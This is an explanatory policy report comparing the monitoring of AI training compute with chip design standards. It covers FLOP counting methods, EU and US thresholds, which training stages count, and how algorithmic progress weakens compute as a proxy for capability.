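# Monitoring Training Compute Compared with Chip Design Standards in AI Governance

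## What training compute is and why governments would track it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It has become one of the main quantities in AI regulation because the most capable general-purpose models have tended to come from the largest training runs, and because those runs need a great deal of expensive hardware in buildings that are hard to hide. A government that wants to know who is building such models can ask developers to count and report their compute. Or it can require AI chips to have certain built-in functions, such as a way to prove their location, and check that the chips in use comply. Policy papers often discuss these together, but the two approaches put the work on different companies and produce different information.

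### Inside a training run

A developer starts with a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. Software then feeds the model data. A language model is given mostly text and has to predict the next word. After each batch of data, the software measures the error in the predictions, called the "loss", and adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have made it slightly smaller. It repeats this process over an enormous quantity of text. Researchers call this long first stage "pre-training". A stage of reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the developer scores the model's attempts at tasks and the software adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the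 frontier* as the stage where models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

Training an AI model consists of multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* counts multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third as two FLOP. FLOP measures the total number of operations, and FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second. The law article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which depends on how fast it went and for how long.

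A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies to a model or its developer. Two are often cited: 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act, and 10^26 FLOP in a US executive order that has since been revoked. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one calculation every second, they would need about 40 million years to do 10^25 calculations, and ten times as long to do 10^26.

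AI chips bring that down to months. An AI chip is a processor designed for this kind of arithmetic, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells for data centres or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives figures for an older Nvidia chip, the A100, which performs at most 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP. To finish in three months, a developer would need roughly 4,100 of them, or 41,000 for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Chips never sustain their peak speed for a whole run, so the true number is higher, though newer, faster chips reduce the number needed. The chips must also exchange results constantly, so developers usually put them close together on very fast networks.

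In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that the compute for a training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26. They assumed a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, the A100's successor, and called that price optimistic. The estimate also leaves out staff and all the compute that a developer uses outside the final pre-training run. According to Our World in Data, which draws on a database by the research nonprofit Epoch AI, the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At the start of December 2026, the highest estimate was about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

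### The 2024 case for compute as a policy lever

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of why governments should care about compute. It argues largely by comparing compute with the other things a developer needs to build a model, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and cannot be recalled once they are public. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Skilled people are hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a government may do to them. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and a chip running one developer's calculations cannot run another's at the same time.

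The paper derives four properties from this. The first is that compute is *detectable*, because large runs take thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s that would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could build underground or inside another industrial site. They acknowledge a more serious gap too, which is that finding a data centre does not identify the models inside it. Identifying them requires someone to monitor and report how the computers are used.

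Compute is also *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, as a last resort by unplugging it. And it is *quantifiable*, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. A footnote in the paper distinguishes quantifying the hardware's capacity from quantifying the compute that went into a particular model. Capacity shows whether a cluster could have trained a model of a given size, but not whether it did.

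The last property is a *concentrated supply chain*, which means that a government with authority over a few companies can oversee nearly all the chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and it depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU designs. These shares date from 2020 to 2023 and may have changed, but the argument holds as long as the number of companies stays small.

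Sastry and colleagues expected governments to regulate how AI is used, as they normally do with products, but thought such rules insufficient for the most severe risks. Running one copy of a finished model takes little compute, so copies are hard to find, and a thief who steals the parameters can run them beyond the reach of any regulator. Some dangers could also arise inside the company before it releases anything. Training is a more practical place to look because it happens before all of this, in a few large facilities.

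Heim and Koessler argued, mostly on practical grounds, that training compute should decide whether a model deserves a regulator's attention. Training compute roughly tracks capability because a model's loss falls predictably as developers add compute, a finding known as "scaling laws". It also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model yet for a capability test. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing the model's architecture or training data. A developer cannot easily game it, because using less compute with the same methods generally gives a weaker model.

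They wanted compute thresholds to serve only as an initial filter, with closer testing to determine what a developer must do, because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk.

This reasoning dates from 2024. When Sastry and colleagues published their paper in February of that year, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 FLOP. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary for general readers by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, notes that several of the original paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI and calls suspicion on that account "healthy". The link between training compute and capability has since weakened. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

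### Measuring use and prescribing hardware

The phrase "compute governance" covers both of the approaches compared here, and they are easily confused. *Compute monitoring* means counting, reporting and checking how much compute developers use for training, without regulating how chips are built. In its simplest form, a developer reports one total per model. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes a broader form in which companies regularly report all their compute by purpose, such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors verify the reports. This would still not require a new chip design.

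A *chip design standard* requires AI chips to have a given function built into their hardware or the firmware that controls it, such as verifying the chip's location or metering its use. Someone also has to check that chips in use have the function and that nobody has altered it.

Monitoring and chip design standards overlap somewhat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty mechanisms by whether they monitor, verify or enforce, and lists on-chip metering under monitoring, alongside cloud companies' billing records. Cloud companies already collect billing records, and Ansari rates these as deployable now, but tamper-resistant metering still needs years of research and development and must then be built into chips. Sorting mechanisms by what has to change makes more sense for comparing costs, and it puts on-chip metering with the design standards.

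A regulator can learn from a compute report how large a training run was and who was behind it, while a chip standard with a location function shows where a chip is, and perhaps that it has not gone to a buyer whom export rules exclude. Neither substitutes for the other. A chip in an Iowa data centre that proves its location every day could be training a frontier model, answering customers' questions for a bank, or sitting idle, and the proof would look the same in all three cases. Sastry and colleagues noted that even full knowledge of where chips are and who owns them gives a regulator limited information, because most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies and use them remotely. A usage meter would come closer to showing what a chip is doing, but a chip receives only a stream of very low-level instructions, and identifying a particular model's training run from them takes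 further work.

Compute reports don't help regulators find smuggled chips, because smugglers don't file them. A developer's report that a new model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, for example, contains no information about chips smuggled through a third country. Hardware has an advantage here because, as Sastry and colleagues observed, functions in the chip "travel with" it and keep working regardless of who owns it or where it is, though they also described hardware enforcement as highly speculative.

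### The claim that reporting costs little and reveals little

A government that could use either approach has an obvious argument for starting with compute reports. The developer already has the figure, so reporting it should take little effort, and a single total should reveal little. A chip standard changes the product for every buyer, including those who don't train large models.

AI companies do appear to know how much compute their training runs use. Heim and Koessler pointed out that companies plan large runs carefully and have a strong incentive to estimate the compute in advance so they can budget for it. That incentive must have grown since. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and a company spending that much would probably track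 how it uses its chips. Anthropic evidently does, since its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how it divides its compute. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that AI companies know the training compute of their leading models and could publish it immediately.

The claim that a compute total reveals little is more doubtful, even though a total leaves out the architecture and the data. Sastry and colleagues, who discussed required reporting as a possible policy without endorsing it, warned that the information would be commercially and strategically sensitive, and that a regulator who collected it from every leading developer would become an attractive target for spies. Developers also behave as though the number matters. According to Our World in Data, about half of the notable models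 in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and many of the gaps are among the newest leading models. When Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed the company's range in December 2026, he conceded that doing so put it at a competitive disadvantage, IT之家 reported. The claim is more plausible for a figure given to a regulator in confidence than for a published one.

A standard for all AI chips would probably apply to a great many customers who will never come near a compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, though some of the rest belongs to other large developers such as Google. How much the standard would burden smaller customers is less clear, and depends on what function it requires chips to have. Nvidia's H100, for example, already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed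 them for debugging and not to resist tampering.

The comparison is also a little unfair to chip standards, which include a means of verification that compute reports lack. Ansari reviewed the rules in the EU, the US and the UK and found that all of them relied on developers' own compute figures, and that none had an independent technical way to confirm that the figures were accurate or that developers had declared every relevant run. Compute reporting looks so cheap partly because nobody has yet paid to verify a report.

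## How training compute is counted

A developer can calculate training compute from the model, by multiplying its size by the amount of data it processed, or from the chips, by multiplying their number by their speed and running time. Both methods are easy and should give roughly the same result. Deciding which calculations to include in the total is harder, and existing guidance differs on this, especially for calculations used to generate data with AI models.

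### From parameters and data

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in the training data, the software runs a "forward pass", in which the model makes its prediction. This means multiplying each parameter by an input and adding the result to a sum, which costs two FLOP per parameter. A "backward pass" follows, to find out how much each parameter contributed to the error. It costs about twice as much, because the software has to carry the error back to the previous layer of the model (two FLOP per parameter) and work out the parameter's own correction (two more). That makes six FLOP per parameter for each token:

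training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. In a "dense" model that is all of them.

The formula leaves out some computation, mainly in the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. That part needs more computation as texts get longer, but the omission is usually small. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) compared the formula with a more detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from the detailed calculation. They wrote the study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, but the views in it are their own. Heim also wrote a similarly titled 2024 paper with Koessler.

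The count of training tokens includes repeats. One model in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) went through the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. A small model can use more compute than a larger one if it trains on enough tokens. Another model in the annex has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train because it processed 36 trillion tokens, while a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

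### From chips and time

The hardware-based method requires no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute = chips × peak speed in FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models. It is below 100% because chips have to wait for data to move through their memory, and some calculations can't start until others have finished. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

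Take a dense model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. The model-based method gives:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose the developer trained it for 45 days, or 3,888,000 seconds, on 16,000 chips at 40% utilisation. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, about that of an Nvidia H100. The hardware-based method gives:

16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,888,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP

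These results are within 4% of each other, which is closer than the estimates for most real models. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to use both, and the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

Utilisation is probably the least reliable of the four inputs. A developer knows how many chips it used and for how long, but it has to measure utilisation during the run. Anyone estimating beforehand or from outside has to guess. In the example above, a bad guess would not matter, because the run exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP at any utilisation over about 16%. If the same chips had run for only 20 days, 40% utilisation would give 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold, and 35% would give 9.7 × 10^24, which is just under it.

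The Commission normally treats a model that generates language, images or video as "general-purpose" if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP. One of the Commission's own examples, an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, is only slightly above that threshold. Officials assumed a utilisation of 50% in their estimate, and at 45% the model would have fallen below the threshold.

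Leading AI developers seem to lean towards the formula. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, accepts both methods in *Measuring Training Compute* but calls the formula more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both figures and that the regulator take the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the two figures differ by a factor of 1.4, the mean is about 18% above the lower one. (Their annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, but here that changes the result by only about 1%.) If a regulator wanted only one method, Erben and colleagues would choose the hardware-based one, because the developer doesn't have to disclose the model's architecture or how much data it used. However, a count of chip-hours doesn't show what the chips were doing, which matters if some kinds of calculation are exempt. The hardware-based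 method also doesn't work for calculations on another company's chips.

The Commission lets developers use any method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%. They report it to two significant figures and describe how they got it. The margin is generous near a threshold, since a developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25. But it is narrower than the typical gap between the two methods. If the methods differ by a factor of 1.4 and a developer reports the lower figure when the higher one is right, the true figure is 40% above the reported one.

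### What belongs in the total

The AI Act's threshold applies to "cumulative" training compute, and one of its recitals (the explanatory passages at the start of the law) mentions pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's general rule is that developers should include all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities when deciding whether it has passed 10^25 FLOP. For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters counts, so one model may have two correct totals. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines aren't legally binding but set out how the Commission will enforce the Act.

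Erben and colleagues propose counting computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. To limit paperwork, they would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total. The Frontier Model Forum sets a stricter limit of 5% on what developers may leave out by approximation, but its guidance covers fewer cases.

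| Does it count? | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and other post-training | No specific rule | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | No rule | Not if other models could use the data | Yes, unless the data are public |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | No rule | No | No |
| Abandoned versions and experiments | No | No | No |
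| Low-precision operations | Yes, the same as any other | Yes, the same as any other | Yes, the same as any other |
| Parameters inactive for a given token | No specific rule | No | No specific rule; the six-FLOP formula is for dense models |

In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce the attempts that the developer scores. Producing a token takes only a forward pass, or two FLOP per parameter, but a developer may generate much more text than it trains on. The six-FLOP formula leaves out the compute used for generation if "training tokens" includes only the text used for updates. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and 10^11 to learn from it, a ratio of more than 500 to one. They would count both, because the moves depended on the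 program's skill at the time and would have been of little use for training another model.

Post-training of language models has often used much less compute than that. For Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI, Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of training on human preferences took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the model's total training compute. For R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason step by step, they estimate that post-training took about 20% of the compute budget.

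The rules differ most on synthetic data. The Commission counts the forward passes that generate private data, including those for samples the developer rejects. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. If the samples are equally long and the generating model is as large as the one in training, generation takes 100 × 2 = 200 units of compute and training on the ten takes 10 × 6 = 60, so generating the data takes more than three times as much compute as training on it.

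Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data whenever another model could use the same data. They argue that a company that makes its own data shouldn't have a higher total than one that buys it, and that auditors would struggle to tell which text in a dataset is synthetic, let alone which model wrote it. They acknowledge that the Act's recital supports counting this compute. The Commission accepts the second argument only for public synthetic data, which it exempts because developers may not be able to tell it apart from other public text. A developer could apparently reduce its total by publishing its synthetic dataset.

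Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for the model phi-4 took compute equal to about 25% of its pre-training budget, though it describes phi-4 as a relatively extreme example. Adding 25% to a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would bring it to about 1.1 × 10^25, over the EU threshold.

Distillation means training a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", typically by matching the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Neither the Commission nor Erben and colleagues count the compute used to train the teacher, though Erben and colleagues do count the teacher's forward passes during the student's training. This exemption can leave out most of the compute behind a model's abilities. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Counting the teacher in full would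 also be awkward, because a developer with ten students would have to include the same training run ten times.

Everyone leaves out failed runs and experiments. The Frontier Model Forum reasons that information from them does not explicitly enter the final model, and the Commission exempts compute that contributed only through what people learnt from it. That makes sense for a figure meant to describe one model, but it is a poor measure of how much research the developer did. A company that ran fifty experiments to find an efficient training method would report the same total as one that read about the method in a paper. Under the Commission's rules, however, a developer that starts a model from the weights of an earlier run must also count that run's compute.

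Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles their speed. All three documents nevertheless count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Erben and colleagues justify this by saying that precision makes only a marginal difference to capability for a given number of operations. A developer using the hardware-based method has to use the chip's peak speed for the number format used in training, or the total may be wrong by a factor of two.

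The paper makes an exception for BitNet, an experimental design with one-bit weights, suggesting that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16. That number is based on BitNet's energy savings, so it in effect weights operations by the energy they use, which is hard to reconcile with counting them all equally.

Both the Frontier Model Forum and the Commission also exclude recomputation. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise compute from six FLOP per parameter to eight without improving the model. A developer that uses the hardware-based method therefore has to measure utilisation by the tokens the chips process, because measuring how busy the chips are would include the repeated work in the total.

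Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parts, and Erben and colleagues count only the parameters in those parts. If the 200 billion parameters in the worked example were the active part of a trillion-parameter model, using the full trillion in the formula would overstate training compute fivefold, giving 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 2.4 × 10^25. For models that aren't dense, the Commission offers a more general formula that multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each.

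### When another company continues the training

Under the EU guidelines, if the original developer trains a model further, the Commission regards the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the old total. If another company modifies the model, the Commission counts only the new compute. It normally treats that company as the provider of a general-purpose model, with its own legal duties, only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the model in the worked example, that threshold is 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

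The company making the changes may not know the original total, since many developers don't publish it. If it can't estimate the total either, the Commission sets the limit at a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models, and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. In the example, this would lower the company's limit from 8 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

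The Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute when the model is larger. A fixed limit would therefore have covered modest changes to large models but not extensive changes to small ones. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the limit for now. A developer may also derive many variants from one pre-trained model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers report only the best variant in a fixed period, such as six months, because assessing every variant would be very expensive and add little information.

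### Epoch AI's objection to a simple sum

Even if every company followed the same rules, the totals might not be very informative. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI argues that adding pre-training and post-training compute is becoming a poor way to judge what a model can do. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, so it hardly mattered how the rest was counted. Epoch AI wrote the article with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, so some of the writers work for a company that compute thresholds affect.

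One problem is that some compute improves a model much more than other compute. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had extra training in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Using that compute for more pre-training would, in its view, have made almost no difference. The comparison is imperfect because o1-high also spends longer on each answer and Epoch AI isn't certain that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o. DeepSeek's R1-Zero gives better evidence. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

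Reasoning training's share of compute was also rising fast. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for it grew about tenfold every three to five months in 2025, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. That pace couldn't have lasted long, because reasoning training that started at a tenth of pre-training compute would have caught up within about half a year. Reasoning training could still become most of the total even if its growth slowed, and Epoch AI thought this could happen soon. A model might then stay well below a threshold and still be more capable than the models the threshold was meant to cover.

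Epoch AI also objects that the usual sum leaves out compute spent on distillation, synthetic data and reward models, the separate models that score attempts during reinforcement learning. The EU's rules include compute spent on private synthetic data, but exclude the training of reward models and of the teacher models used in distillation. Newer techniques are even harder to classify. For instance, the developers of Kimi K2 used AI models to create practice environments, including the tools, tasks and marking schemes.

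The third problem is that a count of training compute leaves out a model's tools and the computing it does for each answer, both of which also affect what the model can do in use.

One remedy would be a weighted sum in which a FLOP of reasoning training counts for more than a FLOP of pre-training, but nobody knows what the weights should be. Epoch AI says researchers don't understand well how each use of compute contributes to capability, and understand even less about how the uses interact, since reasoning training may work better on a stronger base model or with a better reward model. It therefore doubts that adjusting the thresholds would be enough. As of April 2026, the European Commission had not committed to changing the EU's threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

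Like Heim and Koessler, Epoch AI wants governments to keep using compute metrics to pick out models for closer testing. It also calls for research into better metrics, and suggests regulating risky applications of AI, or whole organisations, as well as individual models. With rules for whole organisations, regulators would no longer need to decide which model an experiment, a teacher model or a batch of synthetic data belongs to, since the compute for all of them would count towards one company-wide total. The company would still have to divide that total by purpose, even though a single training run can serve several purposes.

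## What training compute does and does not reveal about capability

A regulator who uses training compute to pick out models for closer attention assumes that compute and capability rise together. They do so quite closely for a given training method, but methods keep improving. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of the year's leading models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's and New York's AI laws.

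### Why larger runs gave better models

A developer with more compute can train a larger model, train it on more text, or both. A larger model can hold more facts and more complicated patterns, and more text gives it more examples to learn from, so it gets better at predicting text. Predicting text well can take skill in the subject, as when a model predicts the next line of a physics solution better because it can do the physics.

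Researchers track the improvement with the loss. They take text that the model hasn't trained on and look up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and at 60% the loss would be 0.51. As compute increases, loss falls along a curve of roughly this form:

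loss ≈ floor + a × (training compute)^(−b)

The floor exists because nobody can predict text perfectly. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues fitted a simpler version without a floor and estimated b at about 0.05. At that value, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The gain is small but regular, and benchmark scores rise as the loss falls. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) therefore treats training compute as a useful proxy for capability.

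Each curve of loss against compute describes one training method. Cleaner data, a better architecture or a better training procedure gives a lower loss for the same compute. If new methods are three times as efficient, a run of 10^26 FLOP produces a model that would have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP with the old ones. Researchers call the larger figure "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Capability follows effective compute, but a compute report contains no information about efficiency.

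### The December 2026 disclosures

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan published the pre-training loss of Anthropic's models back to the first Claude, in response to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. McCandlish, now Anthropic's chief architect, added on social media that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and that many took far less.

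According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan now considers total training compute a much worse guide to capability than pre-training loss, because algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability over the past few years. He also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without putting more than 10^26 FLOP into a single run, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

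Anthropic's scores fit this explanation. The company rates models on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Fable 5, from June 2026, scored 169.9. Opus 5.5, from September, scored 177.4, although Opus models seem to be smaller than Fable models. Size still helped within a generation, since Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. But within three months, better methods or more reinforcement learning had apparently outweighed the difference in size.

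McCandlish gave no figure for any single model and didn't name the ones below 10^26 FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) reported that McCandlish had clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning, so Anthropic didn't lower them by leaving it out. It's still unclear how Anthropic counted synthetic data, and the counting method can change a total by a quarter or more.

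The disclosure also covers only "most" models, so the strongest ones could be above or below the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that the Fable models and the closely related Mythos took more than 10^26 FLOP and that several earlier Opus models took less. If he is right, the threshold still catches the best model of each generation but misses the ones just behind it. If Fable is below it too, the threshold misses the best models of one of the world's leading developers.

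In the findings of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, legislators wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might come to pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. They did not foresee that a leading developer's own models might fall below the threshold.

In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency published a review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the review's main recommendations include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Standards that apply to every company don't need a compute threshold, but the governor's office also wants independent oversight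 of "powerful AI models", which will require someone to decide which models count as powerful.

### What a sixfold yearly gain does to a fixed threshold

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, reaching a given capability will take a sixth of the compute it took the year before, so training runs of the same size will produce more capable models each year.

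| Date | Compute for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 | What a 10^25 FLOP run is worth in December 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| December 2027 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| December 2028 | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP |

The compute needed for a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 15 months. By the end of 2028, the final training run would cost around $2 million at the rental price Heim and Koessler used in 2024, compared with $70 million for 10^26 FLOP. The timing is fairly sensitive to how quickly the required compute falls. Reaching the threshold would take just over two years if the compute fell by a factor of three each year, and one year if it fell by a factor of ten.

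Small developers may not get the full benefit, because many new methods help little in small training runs and more in large ones. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. Applying the sixfold gain year after year means considering smaller and smaller runs, where part of the gain may disappear, so the table's figures for the compute a capability needs are probably somewhat low. The figures also assume that developers have access to the latest methods, which leading companies often keep secret.

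Even so, the trend is a problem for any policy that relies on finding large clusters. backslashN called the Anthropic disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements based on verifying compute, since clusters too small to monitor could become dangerous sooner than the proposals assume. Nesov thought this depended on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, as he supposed, and the methods found since are about three times as efficient, an equally capable model would still take 10^26 FLOP. At the sixfold rate, though, that postpones the problem by only about seven months.

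### How many models a fixed threshold will cover

Better methods let strong models fall below a compute threshold, but bigger budgets push more models over it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26. By the end of 2028, they expect 165 models above 10^25 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (90% interval 45 to 148).

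They made this forecast by assuming that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this share among models of different sizes in the same pattern as from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of training compute. Epoch AI used a somewhat different method and expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment and how many developers compete. It expected more than 200 by 2030.

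These forecasts could be too high for 10^26 FLOP. Both assume that developers will keep putting growing budgets into individual training runs, but if Kaplan is right, a developer can keep up without doing so. The forecasts could also be too low, because both draw on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. For that reason, Kumar and Manning regard their medians as closer to a lower bound, especially for models far below the frontier.

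Many of the models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in 2028 will be weak compared with the best models of that year, but not by today's standards. If the largest training run keeps growing 4.3-fold a year from the estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, it will reach about 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP by then, or 1,700 times the EU threshold. By the arithmetic in the table, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2028 would match one that takes 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP today.

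Whether a fixed threshold covers too many models depends on what regulators are worried about. If a model is dangerous because it can help someone break into a power grid, it stays dangerous after better models appear, and the threshold should fall as methods improve. But if the main concern is new capabilities that nobody has had time to prepare for, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs, so a single fixed number can't address both concerns.

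Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, set at one tenth of the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, which a small regulator could plausibly handle. But it would not have solved the problem that Anthropic revealed. With the largest run at an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the moving threshold in December 2026 would have been 9.4 × 10^25, almost the same as the fixed US threshold, and would probably have missed most of the same Claude models.

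### The case against the proxy, and the replies

In a 2024 primer, the AI developer Cohere argued against relying on compute thresholds because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Developments since then have mostly supported that view. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast over the past two years as over the two years before. The acceleration began around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers began to focus more on reinforcement learning, which can add a lot of capability with relatively little compute.

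A model's measured capability also depends on the settings used to run it, which don't affect its training compute. When Anthropic compared its models with OpenAI's on its own version of the ECI, it tested Claude with the best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public ones, so part of any gap may come from the settings.

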